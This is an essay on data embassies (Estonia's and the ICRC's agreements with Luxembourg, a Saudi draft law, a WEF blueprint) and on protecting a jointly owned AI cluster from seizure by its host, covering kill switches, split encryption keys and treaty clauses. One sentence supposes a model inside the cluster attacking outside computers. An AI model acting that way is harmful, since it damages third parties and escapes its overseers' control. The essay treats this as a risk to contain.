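Estonia keeps copies of its main state registers in a server room in Luxembourg, so that its government could carry on if an attacker destroyed its data centres at home. A 2017 treaty makes the room inviolable, and officials and journalists call such a site a data embassy. Luxembourg has since signed a broader agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that also forbids Luxembourg to break into the ICRC's computers over a network.

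### Why Estonia keeps copies abroad

Estonians do much of their business with the state online, so losing the registers would quickly paralyse the government. Estonia wanted to be able to run its services from abroad after a huge cyberattack or an invasion, and the invader "can only be Russia", according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* reported a first list of ten databases, including those for the treasury, pensions, businesses and identity documents. The servers' location is secret.

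Estonia could also have stored the copies with a commercial cloud company. Patrick Houtsch, who ran Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews (2019) that a cloud customer would not have the same guarantees about how its information is protected or where it is kept. He was promoting his own country's service, but a court can order an ordinary cloud company to hand over a customer's files, and Luxembourg had promised Estonia immunity from such orders.

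Estonia and Luxembourg also decided that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations was not enough, presumably because a server room with no diplomats in it may not count as an embassy. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Convention does not apply to it, so Estonia has to rely on the agreement itself. The government's explanation and the text of the agreement are in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill to approve the agreement.

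### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

Article 3 exempts the room from search and requisition and bars Luxembourg officials from entering without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Article 6 classes everything Estonia stores there as Estonian archives, which are also inviolable. The agreement has no security clause, so Luxembourg, unlike Switzerland at CERN, has not reserved a general right to take precautions.

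Estonia's approval for entry is presumed in a fire or other emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. This exception is broader than CERN's rescue agreement because it covers any official, not only rescue services, and Luxembourg does not have to tell Estonia about the entry. A detective could arguably follow the firefighters in, but would learn little if Estonia had encrypted the disks.

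Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities. Under Article 2, it must also provide the room "in full working condition", while a separate lease sets the rent and other terms. The agreement does not mention electricity or cooling, but a server room cannot work without them, so Estonia could argue that Article 2 covers both throughout the lease. The agreement is clearer about connections. If an event beyond the parties' control cuts them, the room gets the same priority as an embassy.

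Under Article 8, if one side has not named its arbitrator within three months of a request, the other can ask the President of the ICJ to do so. The arbitration clauses that protect the IAEA, CERN and ESO lack this provision.

Either side can end the agreement on 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must guard them as it does its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This rule seems designed for an occupation, in which a government installed by the invader might ask for the data. The agreement does not specify who decides between rival claimants, so Luxembourg would probably have to choose.

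Monaco has made a similar agreement with Luxembourg and, according to Luxembourg's Chambre de Commerce, planned to start using a data centre at Bissen in 2022.

### The Red Cross agreement

The ICRC visits prisoners and helps people caught up in war. It holds medical records, including those of survivors of sexual violence, and notes of confidential talks with armies about their conduct. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the ICRC, explain in *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025) that people might refuse its help, and governments might bar it from prisons, if they thought outsiders could read these files.

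Luxembourg and the ICRC signed their agreement on 1 June 2022, and it took effect on 5 September 2023. The text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 8093* (2022). The ICRC is not an international organization in the usual sense, so Article 2 gives it the status of one. The ICRC has an office in the country and uses space in a data centre.

Much of the wording comes from the Estonian agreement, but the results differ:

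| | Estonia (2017) | ICRC (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What is inviolable | The server room and the data in it | Offices, property, data, communications and the data centre space the ICRC uses |
| Entry in an emergency | Presumed consent | Presumed consent for the data centre, but not for the offices |
| Intrusion over a network | No express rule | Forbidden |
| Electricity | "Full working condition", then the lease | The same if Luxembourg provides the space, otherwise the ICRC's own contract |
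| If a side names no arbitrator | The ICJ's President can appoint one | Nobody else can, since the President can choose only the third arbitrator |
| Notice to end the agreement | 24 months | Six months |

Raab-Gray and Marelli justify presumed consent in the data centre by arguing that a fire there could destroy many other customers' data when no ICRC staff are present. The ICRC got less favourable terms than Estonia on arbitration and notice. Six months may be enough to move data to another country but would not be enough to move a large computing site.

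### Problems the older texts did not foresee

Officials can read an organization's files remotely without entering its premises. Section 3 of the UN's 1946 Convention protects property from interference, but lawyers disagree about whether data count as property. Some think property includes only things that can be legally owned, and it is doubtful that data can be. Others think it is enough that the organization controls the data. Articles 4 and 6 of the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg avoid this dispute by forbidding Luxembourg to interfere with the ICRC's premises, property or archives "by cyber means". The agreement does not define the phrase, but Raab-Gray and Marelli read it as covering remote access, disruption, alteration and surveillance.

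They present such clauses as an interpretation of what inviolability already means. That reading would benefit the ICRC, which has privileges in more than 110 countries, mostly under texts that do not mention hacking. A less generous host could reply that Luxembourg would not have needed the new wording if the old wording were sufficient, so a new organization would be safer with the rule stated explicitly.

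A second problem is that organizations now rent much of their equipment. The IAEA's 1957 agreement might protect a rented server, but the hall around it would not be part of the Agency's seat unless Austria agreed. The ICRC agreement covers the part of a data centre that the ICRC uses, whether it rents the space from the government or a company, and treats the equipment there as the ICRC's own. Estonia's agreement covers only a room that Luxembourg provides and equipment that Estonia owns.

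Some cloud services keep several customers' data on the same machines, so there is no separate room or server to protect. Raab-Gray and Marelli accept that such a facility is probably not the organization's premises, but argue that the data are still its archives as long as it can access, change, delete or move them. The agreement supports this view because it makes the ICRC's data inviolable "wherever located", though this binds only Luxembourg.

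Article 7 makes the ICRC's communications inviolable, "including in the form of data in transit", and prohibits their interception. This protection matters because a state can copy traffic from a cable without going near either end. But messages from Luxembourg to the ICRC's headquarters in Geneva have to cross other countries, which Luxembourg cannot bind.

Orders served on a cloud company are probably the hardest problem. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States can make agreements that let each government directly order the other country's service providers to produce a customer's data. By early 2025 it had signed such agreements with Britain and Australia. An order may forbid the company to tell its customer, and an organization cannot claim immunity from an order it does not know about.

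Three clauses deal with parts of this problem:

- **Agreements with other states.** Under Article 10, if Luxembourg makes such a deal with another country, it must clearly exclude the ICRC's data.
- **Luxembourg's own courts.** Article 8 forbids Luxembourg to allow the disclosure or use of the ICRC's data in legal proceedings without its written consent.
- **Contractors' staff.** Article 16 bis gives individuals who work for the ICRC under contract, including a supplier's employees, immunity for their official acts. A technician at a data centre cannot be made to give evidence about the files he handled. ESO's builders at Paranal had no such protection.

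These protections do not stop a US court from ordering an American company to produce data it controls abroad, because American courts do not have to follow Luxembourg's treaty. The ICRC can largely avoid that risk by choosing suppliers with no American parent and keeping the encryption keys itself.

Under Article 11, Luxembourg must also warn the ICRC without undue delay if it learns that another party's cyber operation is harming or about to harm the ICRC's systems in the country. Luxembourg has no express duty to stop the attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that Luxembourg and the ICRC had to strike a balance, because an organization that relied too heavily on one government's cyber defences could lose its neutrality. They left the details of the warnings to a later agreement between Luxembourg and the ICRC.

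### A Saudi draft and a Forum blueprint

The Luxembourg agreements are binding treaties, but two newer and larger schemes are still proposals. Saudi Arabia's communications and technology regulator, CST (2025), published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025. Despite its name, the draft mostly covers data centres that serve foreign governments and companies.

It provides for three kinds of hub. A private hub serves a foreign government under a bilateral agreement. An extended hub also needs such an agreement, but a company operates it and the foreign government has to guarantee the company's compliance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A virtual hub belongs to an approved service provider, which can choose a foreign country whose courts will have exclusive jurisdiction over its customers' content.

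The Saudi draft protects foreign owners less than Luxembourg's treaties do. According to O'Connell's *KSA*, officials could enter only for critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, and the kingdom would promise connections and resources. But a government usually decides for itself when there is a national emergency, so this exception could work much like a security clause.

Al Tamimi & Company (2025), a regional law firm, writes that the government could also revoke agreements and approvals to protect national interests or because of diplomatic problems. Virtual hubs would keep their privileges for a transitional period of, for example, 120 days. The bilateral agreement would set the period for the other two kinds of hub, so a careful government could negotiate a longer one.

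Across Africa News' blog post *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described the draft law as still under review in June 2026, and the government does not appear to have adopted it since. If adopted, it would be a Saudi statute that the government could amend, so foreign owners would need most of their protection in the bilateral agreements.

The second proposal is the "Global Framework for Innovative and Trusted Digital Embassies", which the World Economic Forum, a private foundation, published with the consultancy Bain & Company in *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). The Forum calls the framework a blueprint, and it is not binding.

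At Davos in January 2026, the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel compared the planned framework to a Vienna Convention for digital embassies, meaning that governments could borrow from it instead of working out every agreement from scratch. The comparison is too generous, since the Vienna Convention binds almost every state. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) records that the Forum planned a 12-month consultation after publishing the draft, so the text may still change in 2027. Switzerland and Malaysia, whose minister also spoke, are interested in hosting digital embassies.

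The Forum wants agreements to settle who may access the data, whose courts have jurisdiction and how the owner can move its work elsewhere. Being able to move would weaken a host's threat to end the agreement. Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's AI work, also said that many countries keep the training of AI models at home and allow only finished models to be run abroad. Governments following that practice would not put their most sensitive computing in a digital embassy.

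### No hostile host has tested them

There is no public report of Luxembourg breaking either agreement. This is some evidence that it has not physically entered the data centres, because an owner would probably notice, but it is little evidence about remote access. A skilled intelligence service could copy files without leaving obvious traces, and an organization that found out might prefer to complain in private.

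Luxembourg also has little reason to break the treaty. It is Estonia's ally in NATO and the European Union. Its government hopes to make the country a centre of digital trust, and raiding Estonia's servers would undermine that. Luxembourg would have little use for Estonian pension records. If it cut off the power, Estonia would still have the originals and could make another copy elsewhere.

That would change if an invader had destroyed or captured the originals. The copy in Luxembourg might then be the only one in friendly hands, and the invader could pressure Luxembourg to surrender it or switch it off. Estonia made the agreement for this situation, so the quiet years since 2017 are little evidence of how well it would hold up.

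The ICRC's position is more delicate because it could recover from losing a copy of its data but might not recover if the data were disclosed. A list of people who had reported abuses by an army would be valuable to that army and its allies. Luxembourg's government may not want such a list, but a friendly country's intelligence service might ask for it.

Saudi Arabia has a stronger interest in the machines. Computer Weekly reported that analysts had expected the hub law to help the kingdom obtain AI chips that the United States restricted. Washington then dropped the restrictions, and Nvidia announced a deal to send the kingdom 18,000 chips. Chips are useful to whoever controls the building, so an AI cluster owned by several states would be more tempting to its host than Estonia's backups. Encryption would also help the cluster's owners less, because a computer normally has to decrypt data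 before it can work on them.

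## An AI cluster owned by several states

Several writers have proposed that states build AI together, often under the name "CERN for AI". Few of them describe the site's legal status, and only two proposals treat seizure by the host government as a central risk. Both would spread the machines over several countries, and neither mentions inviolable premises.

### What the proposals offer

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants a European laboratory for trustworthy AI. It would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, about 25 billion of it for data centres. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* advises against making the laboratory an intergovernmental organization like CERN because that takes too long to set up. It prefers a joint undertaking, a public-private research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European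 Union. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys supercomputers for Europe, was running ten months after it was proposed. CFG based its preference on seven legal requirements, such as flexible hiring and room for commercial work, none of which concerns protection from a host government.

A joint undertaking would still have some protection. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities makes EU premises inviolable, and EuroHPC's founding regulation extends the protocol to EuroHPC. But national computing centres house and operate its supercomputers, so a host could argue that the buildings are not EU premises. The machines are safer, because nobody may take administrative or legal measures against EU property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. The court can also fine governments that ignore its urgent orders, and in 2021 it fined Poland a million euros a day in a dispute over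 judges. However, the protocol binds only EU members. CFG wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, and a data centre in Canada would need a separate agreement with the government there.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, puts more weight on CERN's status, arguing that its privileges and direct government funding make it less vulnerable to political pressure than any national laboratory. It also says no member can abuse its position, because each has one vote in the Council. This is fair for ordinary politics. But CERN's protection on Swiss soil depends on an agreement that has a broad security clause and can be ended with two years' notice, and a host could cut off the electricity without the Council's approval.

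*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and large technology companies, partly modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. The US government would probably make the decisions and notify or consult its allies. Inviolability would mean little under this plan, because the host state would already be running security at the clusters.

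Under Belfield's plan, allies could object or withdraw, but the chips they had helped to buy would stay in the United States. However, the project might send a finished model's weights to licensed bodies in each participating country, in which case an ally that fell out with the United States would still have a working copy.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, deals with seizure most directly. It sets out a plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding members would own most of the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and half of the computing power. MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. All the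 founders' leaders would therefore have access to kill switches, and the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

The plain-English draft treaty in his appendix covers membership, money and votes but not premises, immunities or the kill switches. Enforcement would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any enforcement against itself, and the switches would have to work without a vote. A newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, acknowledges that the United States might refuse the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy that share.

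MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the allies accepted interim terms that favoured Washington in return for a promise to renegotiate. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, but its headquarters agreement with the United States took effect only in November 1976, according to a protocol on Overheid.nl (1983), the Dutch government's legal database. MacAskill's draft follows the same sequence and allows the final terms to wait until five years after AGI. If the owners left the site's status until then, they would be negotiating it after the time when the host was most tempted to seize the site.

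Until it had such an agreement, a project in the United States might have to rely on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. According to the text on GovInfo, the act covers organizations that the country has joined by treaty or under an act of Congress, if the president designates them by executive order. Under the U.S. Code (2016) version, the president can limit an organization's immunities by another order, and can revoke its designation for abuse or "for any other reason, at any time". A president who wanted the machines could therefore remove the protection and send in agents the same day.

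In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) favours one or more companies with shareholders around the world over a new international organization. The companies would be subject to the law of the country where they are based. To deter expropriation, he suggests the legal devices that multinational companies already use, repeated public pledges by the host's leaders, and data centres in several countries. If the host broke its promises, the other governments could seize the data centres on their own soil.

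### A host that wants the machines

The figures in this example are invented. Ten states own a 500 MW cluster in one member's territory. The site has 300 staff, half of them citizens of the host state. At 2 kW per chip, including cooling, it holds 250,000 chips in about 3,500 racks. The weights of its best model take up five terabytes, so anyone with the decrypted weights could copy them over a 10-gigabit connection in 67 minutes. The host's engineers would need two weeks to get captured chips working on their own tasks, if nobody had locked the chips.

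The speeds of the legal remedies are based on precedents. The ICJ took 16 days to order Iran to release its American hostages. The International Chamber of Commerce gives emergency arbitrators in business disputes 15 days to rule, and a treaty could set the same deadline.

| Host's move | Clause that answers it | Remedy and its speed | What the host can do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inspection | Agreed visits with escorts | Staff refuse entry, at once | Plant a device during a visit |
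| Licence suspension | Fixed list of safety laws, with an expert panel | Panel ruling, 30 days if the treaty says so | Stop the work, but copy nothing |
| Power cut | Duty to supply that binds parliament and utilities | Emergency order, 15 days | Stop the work within hours or days |
| Arrest of staff | Immunity for official acts, with notice of arrests | Cancel passwords in minutes, win release in months or years | Question an administrator for hours |
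| Security clause | Precautions only by agreement | Emergency order, 15 days | Copy the weights in 67 minutes |
| Entry by troops | Inviolability and immunity from requisition | Machines lock within hours, court order in 16 days | Copy the weights in 67 minutes, run unlocked chips in two weeks |
| Termination on notice | No exit by the host alone, or long notice | Owners remove the racks in six months | Obstruct the removal |

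A safety inspection is often reasonable, because the site has high-voltage equipment and large stores of fuel. A system of agreed visits like ITER's would suit the site if staff escorted inspectors and kept the inspectors' electronic devices out of the server halls. The danger is that an intelligence officer could pose as a fire inspector and leave a transmitter behind, and staff could easily turn him away only if they knew who he was.

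The host could delay the cluster by suspending a permit for the generators or the cooling water, much as French regulators held up ITER. CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, and the regulators held up one stage of ITER's assembly for longer than that. If CFG's 25 billion euros of data centres lost their value evenly over four years, each idle day would cost the owners about 17 million euros. The host could wait for them to make better offers.

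The power supply gives the host even more leverage. A 500 MW site running on diesel would burn roughly three million litres a day, and the more than 80 tankers needed to deliver it would have to use the host's roads. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, which would need nearly twice as much fuel. No owner could store enough to outlast a dispute, so backup power would only give the staff time to save their work. But a power cut would also help to protect the weights, because the chips' memory loses its contents without current and the copies on disk stay encrypted, so a host that wanted the weights would keep the power on.

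Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so 300 staff can fill at most 60 posts. If the host arrested the 150 who are its citizens or called them up for military service, the rest could fill at most 30, and most of the site would probably have to close. A host that wanted the weights would have a better chance of getting them by quietly arresting two or three administrators at home. A certificate that the administrators had acted officially might eventually free them, but the weights would be better protected if the system suspended the access of anyone who missed a scheduled check-in and required approval from abroad for any copying.

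A host government that wanted to look law-abiding could use a security clause like CERN's to justify searching the computers as a precaution, and finish the search long before any tribunal ruled. The owners should insist on the IAEA's version, which requires agreement on the measures, and rule out any reading or copying of data. Quick action by the host is justified, however, if a model inside the cluster is attacking computers outside it. The agreement could let the host cut the site's outside connections for up to 72 hours, which would stop the attack without anyone entering.

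Troops seizing the cluster would probably cut its cables so that nobody abroad could send a stop command. A kill switch that waits for a signal would then be useless, so it is safer to make the chips run only while they keep receiving fresh authorizations from abroad. If each authorization lasted six hours, the troops could still run the machines for up to six hours, which is plenty of time to copy the weights. Shorter authorizations would leave them less time, but an ordinary cable fault would then stop the whole cluster. A separate system could erase the decrypted weights as soon as the connection failed, but the cluster would have to restart from an encrypted copy after every false alarm.

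The owners have more time to stop the host from using the chips, because the host would need two weeks to get them working and then months to gain much from them.

Terminating the agreement is the slowest move a host could make against the cluster. The owners could send the weights abroad in about an hour, but at 20 racks a day they would need about six months to remove the hardware. The two years' notice in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg would be enough, while the six months that the Red Cross accepted would leave no time to spare. The host could also refuse export papers for the chips, so every protection should last until the last rack has left the country.

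### Is treaty status worth having?

Treaty status would make a seizure plainly illegal. Many governments can lawfully requisition a company's property in an emergency if they pay for it, and Belfield notes that the US Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. A host that occupied an inviolable site could not rely on such a law, so the other owners could agree within hours that it had broken its promise not to enter. If it had made that promise to each of them separately, they would also have a good legal basis for freezing its assets.

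If the seizure were clearly illegal, the people who had to carry it out might also act more slowly. The host would need police commanders, grid engineers, ministry lawyers and some of the site's own staff, and any of them could ask for the order in writing. In December 2024, during President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief martial law, the head of South Korea's special forces was told to drag legislators out of parliament, and he later testified that he had not done it.

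Judges can also hinder a host state. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization, including its mission to the UN in New York. In April 1988, less than two months after the General Assembly asked for its opinion, the ICJ advised that the United States had to go to arbitration under the UN's headquarters agreement. In June a federal judge ruled that the law did not apply to the mission, and the government did not appeal.

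But the police went to Paranal when a Chilean court sent them, and Ecuador's officers took Glas from the Mexican embassy in one night. Officials are probably more willing to refuse an order that threatens their own parliament than one that concerns foreigners' computers. The owners should not count on a refusal.

One reason not to rely on treaty status is the value of the site. Belfield estimates that a 5 GW data centre would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which suggests tens of billions for 500 MW. The strategic value could be far greater. Chile's junta had little use for a telescope, but a government that expected AGI soon might believe that the cluster would determine which country dominated the others. Forethought warns against assuming that countries in that position will behave as they do today. If they behave differently, the many years in which Austria and Switzerland have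 respected the organizations they host are poor evidence about an AI cluster. The threat of sanctions would also deter the host much less if it thought the machines would soon make it too strong to punish.

The host state also supplies electricity and police protection, and a 500 MW site depends on that electricity far more than an ordinary headquarters does.

Bostrom makes a different objection, that long-established property law may hold up better than a scheme invented for AGI. Rich and powerful shareholders in the host country would lose money in a seizure, whereas an intergovernmental organization has few such supporters. But he claims only that this would deter expropriation, and wartime governments have often overridden shareholders. The two approaches are compatible, since MacAskill's project would sell some of its equity to companies and individuals, and the host's pension funds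 could be among the buyers.

A treaty could do harm if it led the owners to put all their chips in one country. They would probably be safer with several sites and no treaty. But legal protection costs very little compared with a data centre, so they have good reason to want both a treaty and several sites.

### Making a seized site less useful

The first step is to split the key that decrypts the weights. Forethought mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, a mathematical method from 1979. Suppose nine founders want any six of them to be able to rebuild a key *s*. A computer picks five random numbers and forms the polynomial

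f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

It then gives each founder one point on the curve, f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(9). Six points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the key. With five points, a curve exists for every possible key, so five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key. (The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number.) A host with one share would therefore need the shares of five other founders to recover the key.

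A split key has a weakness, because its parts normally have to be combined inside the cluster before the chips can use the weights. During training, the weights stay in the chips' memory for months. The owners could use chips that assemble the key internally and erase it if someone tampers with them, but a government with a good laboratory and plenty of time might still get past these protections.

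Spreading the cluster over several host states would limit what any one of them could seize. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2024), a US non-profit, describes a project that would concentrate the largest training runs in one facility. *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, calls for a single project but accepts that it might be physically decentralized. Belfield says that using several sites would cost more, weaken information security and make monitoring harder. He cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites, but that is a poor guide to today's much larger models. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because separate sites can answer different users.

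The other owners could also control the spare parts. Large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. MacAskill's founding members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their place in the chip supply chain, and these states could refuse to supply a host that had seized the site. The refusal would have little effect in the first weeks, and a host willing to strip half the racks for parts could probably keep the rest running for years. But its cluster would shrink and its chips would age while its rivals bought new ones.

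### Clauses the agreement would need

No existing headquarters agreement contains all of the following terms, but most of them have a precedent.

1. **Parties.** The host state signs in its own name, unlike France in ITER's founding treaty, and owes its promises to each owner as well as to the organization.
2. **Timing.** The agreement has the force of law in the host state before the first chip arrives, and no minister or president can end it by decree.
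3. **Premises.** The protected area includes substations, cooling plant and rented space, and the organization decides whether a building is still in use, as the ICJ held for UNRWA.
4. **Entry.** Officials need consent from the director and from a representative of another member. Consent is presumed only for rescue services, who may not connect to, copy or remove anything.
5. **Property and data.** Chips, weights and data are immune from search, requisition and remote access, in peace and war. Intersputnik's *Agreement on Privileges and Immunities*, written for a Soviet-led rival to Intelsat, offers short wording for part of this, immunity from "any form of administrative or judicial intervention".
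6. **Waiver.** Only the owners' council can waive an immunity. Intersputnik has this rule, but here the host should have no vote.
7. **Safety.** The agreement lists the host laws that apply and the number of inspections a year. The host may stop imminently dangerous work at once, but an international panel reviews the order within 30 days.
8. **Security.** The host may propose precautions but not impose them, except for a short cut in outside connections during an attack from the site.
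9. **Supplies.** Electricity, water, telecommunications and banking continue during any dispute. The duty binds the legislature and private utilities, which UNRWA's treaties did not do expressly.
10. **Protection.** The host must guard the site against intruders and mobs, and must compensate the owners if it fails to take reasonable steps.
11. **Staff.** Employees and contractors have immunity for official acts, and the organization's certificate is presumed correct. The host reports any arrest within a day, allows visits and exempts essential staff from military service. The organization keeps a dated staff list abroad.
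12. **Disputes.** The parties name the arbitrators when they sign, so that nobody can block a case by refusing to appoint one. Any owner can sue, an emergency arbitrator rules within 15 days, and the organization's own rules prevail until then.
13. **Agreed penalties.** If the host enters by force, the other owners may lock the machines, suspend its share of the computing time and stop chip deliveries without waiting for a ruling.
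14. **War and coups.** The owners ban military work or move it to a separate site. A named body, without the host's vote, can suspend a member's share when that member goes to war or rival governments claim power there.
15. **Exit.** The host cannot end the agreement alone, or must give at least two years' notice. The owners may export all equipment and data, and the protections last until they have finished.
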